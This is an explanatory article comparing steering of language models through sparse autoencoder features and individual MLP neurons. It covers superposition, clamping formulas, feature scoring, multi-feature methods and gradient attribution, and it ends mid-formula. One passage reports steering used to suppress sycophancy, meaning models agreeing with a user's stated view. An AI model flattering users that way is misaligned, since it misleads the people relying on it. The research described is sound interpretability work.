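# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features or with individual neurons: cost, faithfulness and side effects

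## Neurons, learned features and what steering changes

A large language model turns text into vectors of numbers, transforms them through several dozen layers, and outputs a probability for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Steering means changing what the model writes by altering some of the intermediate numbers, called activations, while it runs, without changing its weights. For example, someone who wants the model to mention baseball looks for an internal quantity associated with baseball and increases it.

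Language models can be steered with neurons or with features. A neuron is a number the model already computes. A feature is an entry in a dictionary that researchers learn afterwards by training a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on recordings of the model's activations. The two come from quite different research traditions, but steering with either uses nearly the same arithmetic.

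### The residual stream and the gated MLP

Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each block reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. An experimenter can add a vector to the stream in the same way, and later layers receive no separate signal that it came from outside the model.

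Older MLPs had two weight matrices. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaced the first one with a pair, usually called "gate" and "up", and the design spread: *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that took up one version of it. In a gated MLP each hidden activation is a product:

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

Here x is the block's input, gᵢ and uᵢ are the gate and up weights for unit i, and σ is a smooth function that stays near zero for negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs roughly unchanged. The number aᵢ is an MLP neuron. A third matrix, "down", gives each neuron a fixed output-weight vector wᵢ, whose length equals the width of the stream. The block's output is the sum a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … over all its neurons.

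A neuron is a detector attached to a vector, wᵢ, but its up factor can be negative, in which case the neuron writes −wᵢ. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts every neuron as two units for this reason. A strongly active neuron responds to the sum of its gate and up weights for one sign and to their difference for the other, and those two directions are close to perpendicular. Pushing a neuron up and pushing it down can therefore be unrelated interventions.

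The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google DeepMind, has 42 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). The paper also lists a feed-forward dimension of 28,672, which evidently counts the gate and up projections together, since the published parameter total only works out with 14,336 neurons per layer. That is four neurons per stream dimension in each layer, and about 600,000 in the whole model.

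### Why one neuron can carry several concepts

Researchers use a dictionary of learned features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In this account, a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space, where each neuron is one axis, and the directions overlap slightly. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

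*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons must represent red, green and blue. Red is at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2), spaced evenly around a circle. A dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) both land on (1/3, 0), so no later computation can tell them apart. If the colours are sparse enough that at most two are ever present together, each point corresponds to only one mix of colours, and two neurons are enough to represent all three.

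The example also shows how superposition affects steering. Raising the second neuron alone moves the point along (0, 1), towards green and away from blue in equal measure. Adding green by itself requires raising the second neuron and lowering the first, but even this changes how later layers read red. If one unit of green is added to pure red, a later layer that reads red by taking a dot product gets 1/2 instead of 1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call this leakage interference, and it occurs even with a perfectly chosen direction whenever neighbouring features are active.

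Elhage and colleagues gave small networks five features to store in two dimensions. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Ivanitskiy and colleagues put bounds on an idealised version in which features are either on or off. With d neurons and n well-spread features, a single readout layer almost always recovers which features are on if at most about d/log n are on at once. To guarantee recovery for every possible combination, the limit drops to about √d. It is less settled how far these results apply to real language models, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise.

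### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. It takes an activation vector x from one chosen site in the model, and its encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature activations, z. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, lightly simplified:

z = φ(xE + b)

x̂ = zD + c = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are offsets, and φ is a function that sets most entries to zero. In the SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen use, φ passes a value unchanged if it clears a learned threshold and returns zero otherwise. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂, a weighted sum of the few directions dⱼ whose features are on. Training minimises

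‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy, and the second is the number of active features times a penalty λ. A larger λ buys shorter descriptions at the price of a worse copy.

This loss has no term for concepts or for the model's next-token predictions. Features often have a recognisable meaning, but people label them afterwards, usually with the help of another language model when there are many to label. Each feature has two vectors, one in the encoder that detects it and one in the decoder that writes it, and these can point in different directions. Jørgensen and Hansen use the decoder direction to represent the feature, because the encoder vector also has to cancel out whatever else is in the signal.

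A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore substitutes for the MLP's computation, whereas an SAE only reconstructs a vector that the model has already produced.

### Two ways to add a vector

Suppose an experimenter raises the activation aᵢ of MLP neuron i by δ and leaves the other neurons alone. The block's output is a sum over neurons, so only neuron i's term changes, from aᵢwᵢ to aᵢwᵢ + δwᵢ, where wᵢ is the neuron's output weight vector. The block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream also shifts by δwᵢ.

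With a feature the route is longer. The experimenter encodes x, raises zⱼ by δ, decodes, and adds back the error e = x − x̂, the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reproduce. The result is

(x̂ + δdⱼ) + e = x + δdⱼ

The reconstruction cancels. Everything about the SAE drops out except one row of its decoder, and one could delete the rest of the dictionary and add the vector by hand. Clamping the feature to a fixed value only makes δ depend on what the encoder currently reads. (Leaving out e is another matter: the model then continues from the SAE's imperfect copy of x, which is an extra change that nobody asked for.)

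Both methods add a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, but the numbers reported for each are not directly comparable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) multiplied neurons by factors between −4 and 4, while Jørgensen and Hansen set features to values from 100 to 575. The distance the stream moves is the change in activation multiplied by the length of the corresponding vector.

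The result for neurons also assumes that nothing stands between the MLP's output and the stream. In Llama 3 nothing does. Gemma 2 is different, and so, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), are Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, write the layout as

y = x + Norm(Module(Norm(x)))

with a second normalisation after the block. The one in Gemma 2, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If m is the MLP's output, raising a neuron now contributes Norm(m + δwᵢ), which is not Norm(m) + δwᵢ. As *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) points out, every output of RMSNorm lies on one fixed ellipsoid, so the block can only write so much, however large δ gets.

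Because normalisation fixes the size of the layer's output, increasing one neuron's contribution shrinks the others'. Set all gains to one and suppose δwᵢ is as long as m and at right angles to it. After normalisation, each part contributes 71% of what m usually does. If δ is doubled, the steered neuron's share rises to 89% and everything else falls to 45%. Strong neuron steering in a Gemma model therefore weakens the rest of the layer's contribution, whatever the neuron represents. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the same extra step in Gemma 2's attention block. A feature added directly to the residual stream avoids this normalisation because it enters afterwards. Both methods are still affected by the normalisation at the *input* of each later block, which divides the whole stream, including the addition, by its overall size. An addition that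 makes the stream longer therefore shrinks everything else in the input to each later block.

### Where the directions differ

The model learns the vector wᵢ while training to predict text, and it adds a multiple of wᵢ to its activations every time the neuron fires. Steering with wᵢ therefore makes a kind of change the model already makes, though perhaps at a size that never occurs without steering. The vector dⱼ is an estimate, learned by training a second network to copy the model's activations, and later layers may or may not use that direction.

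Neurons and learned features also differ in number. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if each sign counts separately, while some of the dictionaries that Shabalin and Piotrowski compare them with have 262,000 features for that one layer. A larger set is more likely to contain a unit for a specific concept, but there is more to search.

Neurons and SAE features also differ in where they can intervene. Steering a neuron changes the output of its own layer's MLP, while an SAE feature can be steered at whichever site the SAE was trained on. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for all layers and sub-layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A feature learned from the residual stream halfway through the model can capture what many earlier blocks wrote jointly, which no single neuron's output vector was trained to do.

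The number of units changed is a poor measure of how much an intervention disturbs the model. Steering with a feature changes one unit where neuron methods may change a hundred, but the feature is a single unit only in its own dictionary. Its decoder direction may be a blend of many neurons' output vectors, and once it is added to the residual stream, every neuron in every later layer takes dot products with it. Halfway up Gemma 2 9B, that means about 300,000 neurons. A single neuron's output vector spreads just as widely. Features and neurons are also not always distinct. Across 13 open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that close to half of the features active in late layers nearly copy one neuron, both in what they detect and in what they write, so steering with one of these features is close to steering the neuron.

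### What papers call a neuron

Ivanitskiy and colleagues define a neuron as any output coordinate of an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus an offset). By that definition, the gate value gᵢ·x, the up value uᵢ·x and every coordinate of the MLP's output are neurons, but aᵢ, the product of the gate and up values, is not. Arora and colleagues use the term "neuron basis" for MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, though their main claim concerns only the hidden activations aᵢ. Other work steers single coordinates of an attention head's output, before the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, and also calls those coordinates neurons.

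MLP neurons, coordinates of an attention head's output and dimensions of the residual stream can all be steered. Adding δ to a coordinate of a head's output adds δ times one column of the head's output matrix to the stream, much as with an MLP neuron. Adding δ to a single dimension of the stream changes only that entry. The three differ in whether there is reason to expect an individual axis to be meaningful. Rotating the residual stream, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour in which each stream dimension holds a different mixture. The coordinates inside an attention head can be rotated in the same way. MLP hidden activations can't be, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis fixed in this way a privileged basis, and typically use the word "neuron" only for units in such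 a basis.

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits, small sets of units that account for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B on a test of subject–verb agreement. Circuits made of MLP hidden activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Earlier comparisons used the output coordinates as the neuron baseline, so a finding that SAE features beat "neurons" may apply to units that few defenders of neurons would choose.

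### Three questions under the name of faithfulness

"Faithful" is equally ambiguous. It can refer to reconstruction error, which is how much of x is missing from x̂. Papers often report this as the fraction of variance unexplained. The model's full set of neurons has no such error because its activations are what is being reconstructed.

Circuit faithfulness concerns behaviour. Arora and colleagues replace every unit outside the circuit with its average value over a dataset and see how much of the behaviour survives, on a scale where 0 is the score with all units averaged and 1 is the intact model:

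faithfulness = (circuit − all averaged) / (intact model − all averaged)

In the agreement test, the score is the gap between the model's logits (its raw outputs before they become probabilities) for the right and wrong verb forms. If this gap is 4 for the intact model, 0 for the fully averaged model and 3 for the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

Reproducing an MLP's output more accurately does not always bring a model's predictions closer to the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, about 50 of them, and added a trained linear correction. The resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model using transcoders, even though the neurons reproduced the MLP's output much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

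Jørgensen and Hansen treat steering as the test of whether a unit's label is valid, meaning that altering the unit does what the label predicts. A label drawn from the texts on which a unit fires may reflect a quirk of those texts, whereas an intervention shows what the unit causes. A unit can contribute to an output and still fail this test. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted 23 neurons with high attribution scores (estimates of how much each contributed to the output) into six groups by their descriptions. Scaling down the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as the label predicts. Four other groups also behaved as described, but scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. The experiment used a single prompt and a scaling factor chosen separately for each group, so even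 the five successes are a fairly lenient test of the labels.

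## How steering with a sparse autoencoder feature works

The best-known case of feature steering comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature's activation far above its normal range, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude, for a day. Jørgensen and Hansen used the same steering procedure two years later.

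### From dictionary to steered text

An experimenter first needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, for one layer of the model. Training one takes a lot of computing, so most researchers download one from Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, its counterpart for Llama 3.1 8B. Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs for layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Each has about 131,000 features, of which 10 or 11 are active on an average token. No dictionary is a complete list of what a layer represents. Paulo and Belrose (cited by Jørgensen and Hansen) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

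The features then need labels. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists such labels for many Gemma Scope features. The experimenter searches the labels for the desired concept, picks a feature and chooses a value α for it.

The model then runs as usual up to the chosen layer, where the steering code encodes the activation vector x, replaces the chosen feature's value with α, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. The modified vector passes to the remaining layers, which run unchanged. Jørgensen and Hansen do this at every token, including the start-of-text token.

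The outputs in their examples all contain the feature's concept, but only the first still answers the question. With an "alcohol" feature clamped at layer 17, Gemma gave the correct French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With a "China" feature clamped at layer 32, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. An "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney in which he starts life as a plain-looking bird.

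### What clamping adds to the stream

Because the steering code restores the reconstruction error e, raising a feature by δ only adds δ·d_f to the stream, where d_f is the feature's decoder direction. Clamping makes δ equal to α − z_f, where z_f is the feature's current value, so the model continues from

x + (α − z_f)d_f

Poor reconstruction therefore does no harm at the steered layer. The risks are that later layers don't use the direction d_f for the concept, that d_f also carries other concepts, or that the feature's label is wrong.

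The edit still depends on the encoder for z_f, the feature's current activation. If α is 300, the edit adds 300·d_f at a token where the feature is off and 260·d_f where its activation is already 40. The encoder's value matters little at high steering strengths but a great deal for suppression, where α is zero. The edit then subtracts z_f·d_f where the feature is active and does nothing elsewhere, so any trace of the concept that the encoder misses stays in the residual stream.

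Clamping also doesn't guarantee that the feature's activation would be α if the steered vector were encoded again. The encoder would use the dot product of the steered vector with the feature's *encoder* vector, which may differ from d_f, so the new activation could be above or below α. The activations of other features whose encoder vectors overlap with d_f would change too.

Other papers use other formulas. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, raise the feature by s·a_max, where a_max is the largest activation of any feature at that position and s is the strength. As they write it, the model then continues from the decoder's output alone, which amounts to

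x + s·a_max·d_f − e

Here the SAE's reconstruction error does not cancel, so it may cause some of the change in the model's text. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) skip decoding and add α·m_f·d_f directly to the stream, where m_f is a scale such as the feature's maximum activation. A strength of 10 is therefore a different intervention in each of these papers, even with the same feature.

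### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

After Golden Gate Claude, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested feature steering on a more practical problem, social and political bias. Arad and colleagues cite that 2024 study for the observation that a feature's effect on the output may not match the inputs that activate it. The usual feature labels describe only those inputs.

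Arad and colleagues score the two separately. Both scores begin with the logit lens, which translates an internal vector into words. They pass the feature's decoder direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are the tokens the direction would promote most if later layers didn't change it.

To compute the *input score*, they take between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and find the token with the strongest activation in each. The score is the fraction of those tokens that appear in the list of 20. A high score means that the feature fires on the same words its decoder direction points towards.

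For the *output score*, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by a large amount (s = 10). They then look at how the model ranks the tokens on the list as possible next words. If r is the rank of the best-placed one, p its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

and subtract the value of P without steering. The vocabulary is so large that the bracket is almost 1 for any token near the top, and on a neutral prompt the unsteered value is close to zero. The score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model's next word will be the best-placed word on the list.

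Two features of Gemma 2 show the difference between a high input score and a high output score. The first, in layer 8, has several spellings of "primary" at the top of its list and fires on that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength doesn't visibly change how the model continues "She saw a …", and at high strength the model writes "school school school". The second, in layer 22, has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model writes about a girl in a crowd whose hair is a mess, and when the strength is too high, it writes "hair hair hair".

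The word "school" suggests why a feature that detects a concept can be poor at producing it. A language model predicts the next word, so at each position it has to represent the current word, among other things. If a direction marks the current word as "primary", later layers produce whatever tends to follow "primary". Arad and colleagues found the same pattern in features that score highly on both measures. These features do change the output, but towards words that usually accompany the concept. A feature whose list is headed by "contact" made the model write about "lenses", and one headed by "long" produced "term".

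A feature's input and output scores also depend on its layer. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features typically had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

To test whether the output score predicts steering, they steered with each feature on 50 neutral openings and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average across all features was about 0.5 to 0.6. Dropping features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of them, raised the average by around 0.4. Keeping only features with scores above 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made little difference. This test is partly circular because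 the output score and the measure of success use the same list of 20 tokens. The output score also improved the SAE results on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text. This is better evidence because the rater isn't given the list. The score still favours concepts tied to a few particular words, so a feature for a polite tone, or for agreeing with the user, might steer well but score badly.

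### Labelling features from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen start with texts that people have already labelled and look for the feature that matches each label, rather than asking a language model to guess what a feature means.

1. They take posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and append the comments. The tags that users gave their posts, such as "baseball", are the labels.
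2. They run every post through Gemma and the SAE, and record the fraction of its tokens on which each feature fires.
3. They turn each feature into a yes-or-no test, which a post passes if that fraction exceeds a threshold. They try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.
4. They score how well each feature's test agrees with each tag, and keep the threshold that gives the best score.
5. They discard tags with too few posts (50 is the cut-off) and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

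The score in step 4 is a variant of F1, a standard measure of agreement:

score = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP counts the posts that have the tag and pass the test, FP those that pass without having the tag, and FN those that have the tag but fail. Ordinary F1 sets w to 1, which makes scores for rare and common tags hard to compare. Jørgensen and Hansen set

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a reference share, the same for every tag. The result is the F1 that the test would get if every tag were equally common. They choose π₀ = 0.001, so for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, w is about 10 and every false alarm counts tenfold.

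Suppose 100 posts out of 10,000 have the tag "baseball". A feature picks out 60 of them and 20 other posts with a loose threshold, but 40 of them and only 2 others with a strict one. Ordinary F1 is higher for the loose threshold (0.67 versus 0.56), while the calibrated score is higher for the strict one (0.50 versus 0.33). Jørgensen and Hansen think favoring the strict threshold suits their data because people leave tags out more often than they add irrelevant ones. For example, a post about doctoral applications may mention Europe in passing without having a "Europe" tag, and a strict threshold excludes passing mentions. Their follow-up makes the calibration look less important, because ordinary F1 also seemed able to do well once they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50.

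The researchers then tested the labels by steering. For each pair, they clamped the feature at a range of values while the model answered 20 ordinary instructions. They chose the best value for each pair using different instructions from the ones they scored. On AxBench, the features from several forums came close to a fine-tuning baseline. They tuned the method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, but it also worked on layer 17 and the other four.

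The procedure improves steering partly by finding features that steer well under either label, not only by giving features better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected features with a random sample, using the original Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected features still steered better, even without the output-score filter.

Removing the output-score filter also did little harm in the main experiment. This is in tension with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the texts on which a feature fires are little help in predicting how well it steers. The two papers may be measuring different things. The input score is based on the single token on which a feature peaks, which favours features for particular words, like "primary". The tag-matching method tests whether a feature keeps firing throughout a post on one subject. Such a feature looks more like a representation of the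 topic, which is relevant to what comes next as well as to what the model has just read.

The method finds only concepts that somebody has tagged, and so far the evidence for it comes from one model. Jørgensen and Hansen tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Llama Scope dictionaries but could not steer it well.

### Whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better

Wang and colleagues tested whether someone with several SAEs to choose from should choose the one with the clearest features. They trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,000 features, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model they combined five SAE designs with six levels of sparsity, from about 50 active features per token to about 820.

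Wang and colleagues scored each SAE on interpretability and steering. For interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. The score is the fraction of predictions that were correct. For steering, they used 100 labelled features from each SAE and rated the steered text following AxBench.

They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs to test whether the more interpretable SAE in each pair was also better at steering. It was in about 65% of pairs, against 50% expected by chance. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), which is roughly the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree.

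Wang and colleagues suspected that features that could not steer the model were obscuring the relationship, so they tried to filter them out using Δ Token Confidence, a measure of how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. In their final version, they take the negative logarithm of the top token's probability with the feature amplified and subtract the same quantity without amplification. If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the value falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They rank features by the absolute size of this change, divide the ranking into tiers, test how well subsets steer, and keep the best subset for each SAE.

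The criterion selects features that affect the next word, regardless of concept, so only a feature's label indicates what the effect is. Even so, the selected features beat those chosen by output score by 41% on Gemma 2 2B, 37% on Qwen and 13% on Gemma 2 9B. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% instead compares how much each method improves on no selection and averages the gap in percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent across SAE designs, but in their results the output score is ahead in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and design, once by a wide margin. Choosing the best subset by its steering score may also inflate the method's results somewhat.

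With the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation compares whole SAEs, so it means that an SAE whose features are easier to describe on average doesn't have better top steering features. It doesn't mean that, within one SAE, a feature with an accurate label steers worse than one with a vague label.

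Wang and colleagues measured how well interpretability predicts steering at different levels of sparsity. The link was strongest in their sparsest SAEs (τ of 0.54 at about 50 active features) and absent or slightly negative in the densest, though each level has only 15 SAEs and the intervals are wide. Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well the features steer, and saw little difference between high- and low-sparsity Gemma Scope SAEs. The two results are compatible, although Jørgensen and Hansen present theirs as a contrast with the earlier finding, because sparsity could make labels a better guide without making the best features steer any better. On this evidence, someone who already has a good way of choosing features has little reason to insist on a very sparse dictionary.

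### Steering with several features at once

A broad behaviour such as toxicity may not correspond to a single feature or layer. Two methods from August 2026 select groups of features. Both steer by adding a fixed vector built from several decoder directions, rather than by clamping the features.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, look for features that form a chain through the model. They use SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B, or five of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and run two sets of prompts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They link a feature to another at the next SAE layer if both are active on the same prompt and the cosine between their decoder directions is above 0.10. They then subtract how often each link occurs in the contrasting set from how often it occurs in the target set, and keep the 30 links with the largest differences. At each layer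 ℓ, they average the decoder directions of the linked features into a vector v_ℓ. While the model runs, the stream at that layer becomes

x + λ·v_ℓ

with the same strength λ at every layer, and a negative λ to suppress the behaviour.

Saadatinia and colleagues call the result a circuit, but a link in it means only that two features were active together and point in vaguely similar directions. A cosine of 0.10 is well above the magnitude of about 0.02 typical of random directions in a stream 2,304 numbers wide, but it still corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees. They describe the two conditions as indicators that approximate causal influence without establishing it. The circuits in Arora and colleagues' work are stronger evidence of that influence because they use attribution to estimate each unit's effect on the output.

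They tested CircuitSteer on two toxicity datasets, on expressions of anger and on sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated view). It was the only one of nine methods to measurably reduce the target behavior within their fluency limits in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and it gave the largest reduction in three. Inference-Time Intervention, which steers attention heads, reduced the behavior more than CircuitSteer in four combinations but had no acceptable setting in three others.

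The evidence that several layers are better than one is mixed. Saadatinia and colleagues state that every component of their method was necessary, and only the full method worked on sycophancy in Gemma. On sycophancy in Llama, however, a single-layer version reduced the behaviour more (0.193 against 0.128) and disturbed fluency less. Dropping the cosine condition slightly improved the result on toxicity in Gemma. Coordinating layers seems to help with some behaviours in some models, but nobody has yet shown how to predict which ones.

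*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) addresses feature splitting within one layer, the tendency of an SAE to divide one concept among several similar features. Methods that steer with many features usually rank them by a statistic, such as the difference in average activation between toxic and harmless text, and use the top k. Liu and colleagues found that increasing k often brought no further improvement or made steering worse. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and some of these mixtures steered better than the original top 100.

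Their alternative method goes down the same ranking, but for each feature it picks, it also adds a few features from a wider pool, choosing those with the most similar decoder directions. It stops when the set reaches k features. Each added feature's usual weight is multiplied by its cosine similarity to the nearest feature picked from the ranking, so a feature with a similarity of 0.3 gets 30% of its usual weight.

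Liu and colleagues added this step to four existing selection methods on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, with three tasks per model. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on detoxification in Llama, where the success rate of selection by mean difference rose from 80.8% to 85.3%.

Their five top-ranked features for detoxification in Gemma, by mean difference, include one for anger and one for vulgar language. According to Neuronpedia, the other three are about creativity in the arts, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. Either those labels are wrong, or the ranking picks up features that have little to do with toxicity. Similarity between feature directions doesn't show which explanation is right. The anger feature's neighbours are about profanity and negative reactions, but their cosine similarities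 to it are only about 0.2. The medical feature's closest neighbour, at 0.44, is labelled as punctuation.

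## How attribution finds neurons and circuits to steer

Steering with neurons doesn't require a dictionary, but the experimenter still has to find the right neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 in its MLPs. Attribution methods score each neuron by how much it contributed to a particular output, such as the word "Austin" in answer to a question about Texas. The experimenter then changes the highest-scoring neurons and checks whether the output changes as expected.

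### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They phrased each of 27,738 facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, in several ways. For each phrasing, they scored BERT's MLP neurons by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer, and kept those with at least a fifth of the top score. They then discarded neurons that didn't recur across most phrasings of the same fact, reasoning that these were responding to the wording.

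About four neurons per fact passed the cut-off. This is weak evidence that BERT stores facts compactly, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for being very active moved the probability by less than 2%.

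Dai and colleagues called these units knowledge neurons. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the same method finds neurons for grammar just as easily. In BERT, it picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made words like "several" less likely before a noun, as expected. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word is only more common with plural nouns and can also go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

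These edits also rarely changed BERT's choice of word. On the grammar tests, suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on two other models, in which knowledge-neuron editing produced the intended new answer between 2% and 48% of the time. An answer can lose 29% of its probability and still be the model's first choice, for example if it drops from 0.90 to 0.64.

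Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a related method that rewrites MLP weights instead of changing activations. After ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer about the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". They concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. That distinction may not matter to someone who only wants to steer a model, but the result suggests that an edit found with one phrasing may not carry over to another.

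### Scoring neurons with gradients

The most direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is activation patching. The experimenter picks a number S that summarises the output, such as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. The experimenter then records the neuron's activation, a, on the prompt of interest ("The parents") and its activation, a′, on a contrasting prompt ("The parent"), reruns the first prompt with a replaced by a′, and measures how much S changes. Each neuron at each token needs its own run, so a 20-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B would take about nine million runs.

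Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

attribution = (a − a′) × ∂S/∂a

The gradient ∂S/∂a is the rate at which S changes when a changes very slightly. One backward pass computes it for every neuron, so the whole procedure takes that pass plus one forward pass for each of the two prompts. If there is no natural contrasting prompt, a′ is set to zero and the score is the activation times its gradient.

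The formula assumes that S changes at a constant rate from a to a′, which is often false. Suppose S rises by 1 for each unit of a until a reaches 2.5 and then stays flat, with a at 10 and a′ at 0. The gradient at 10 is zero, so the neuron gets a score of zero, although setting a to 0 would lower S by 2.5.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient at n points along the way:

attribution = (a − a′) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n

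Here gₖ is the gradient of S when the neuron's activation is a′ + (k/n)(a − a′), which moves from near a′ at the first step to a at the last. In the example, ten steps set the activation to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other eight, so the score is 10 × 0.2 = 2. This is much better than zero but still below the true 2.5. More steps would bring it closer, but each needs another backward pass. Dai and colleagues used 20 steps, starting from zero, and Arora and colleagues used 10.

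### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It computes the gradient in a simplified version of the model with most of the nonlinearity taken out. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the rules for this from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. The formula looks familiar:

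attribution = (a − a′) × ∂S*/∂a

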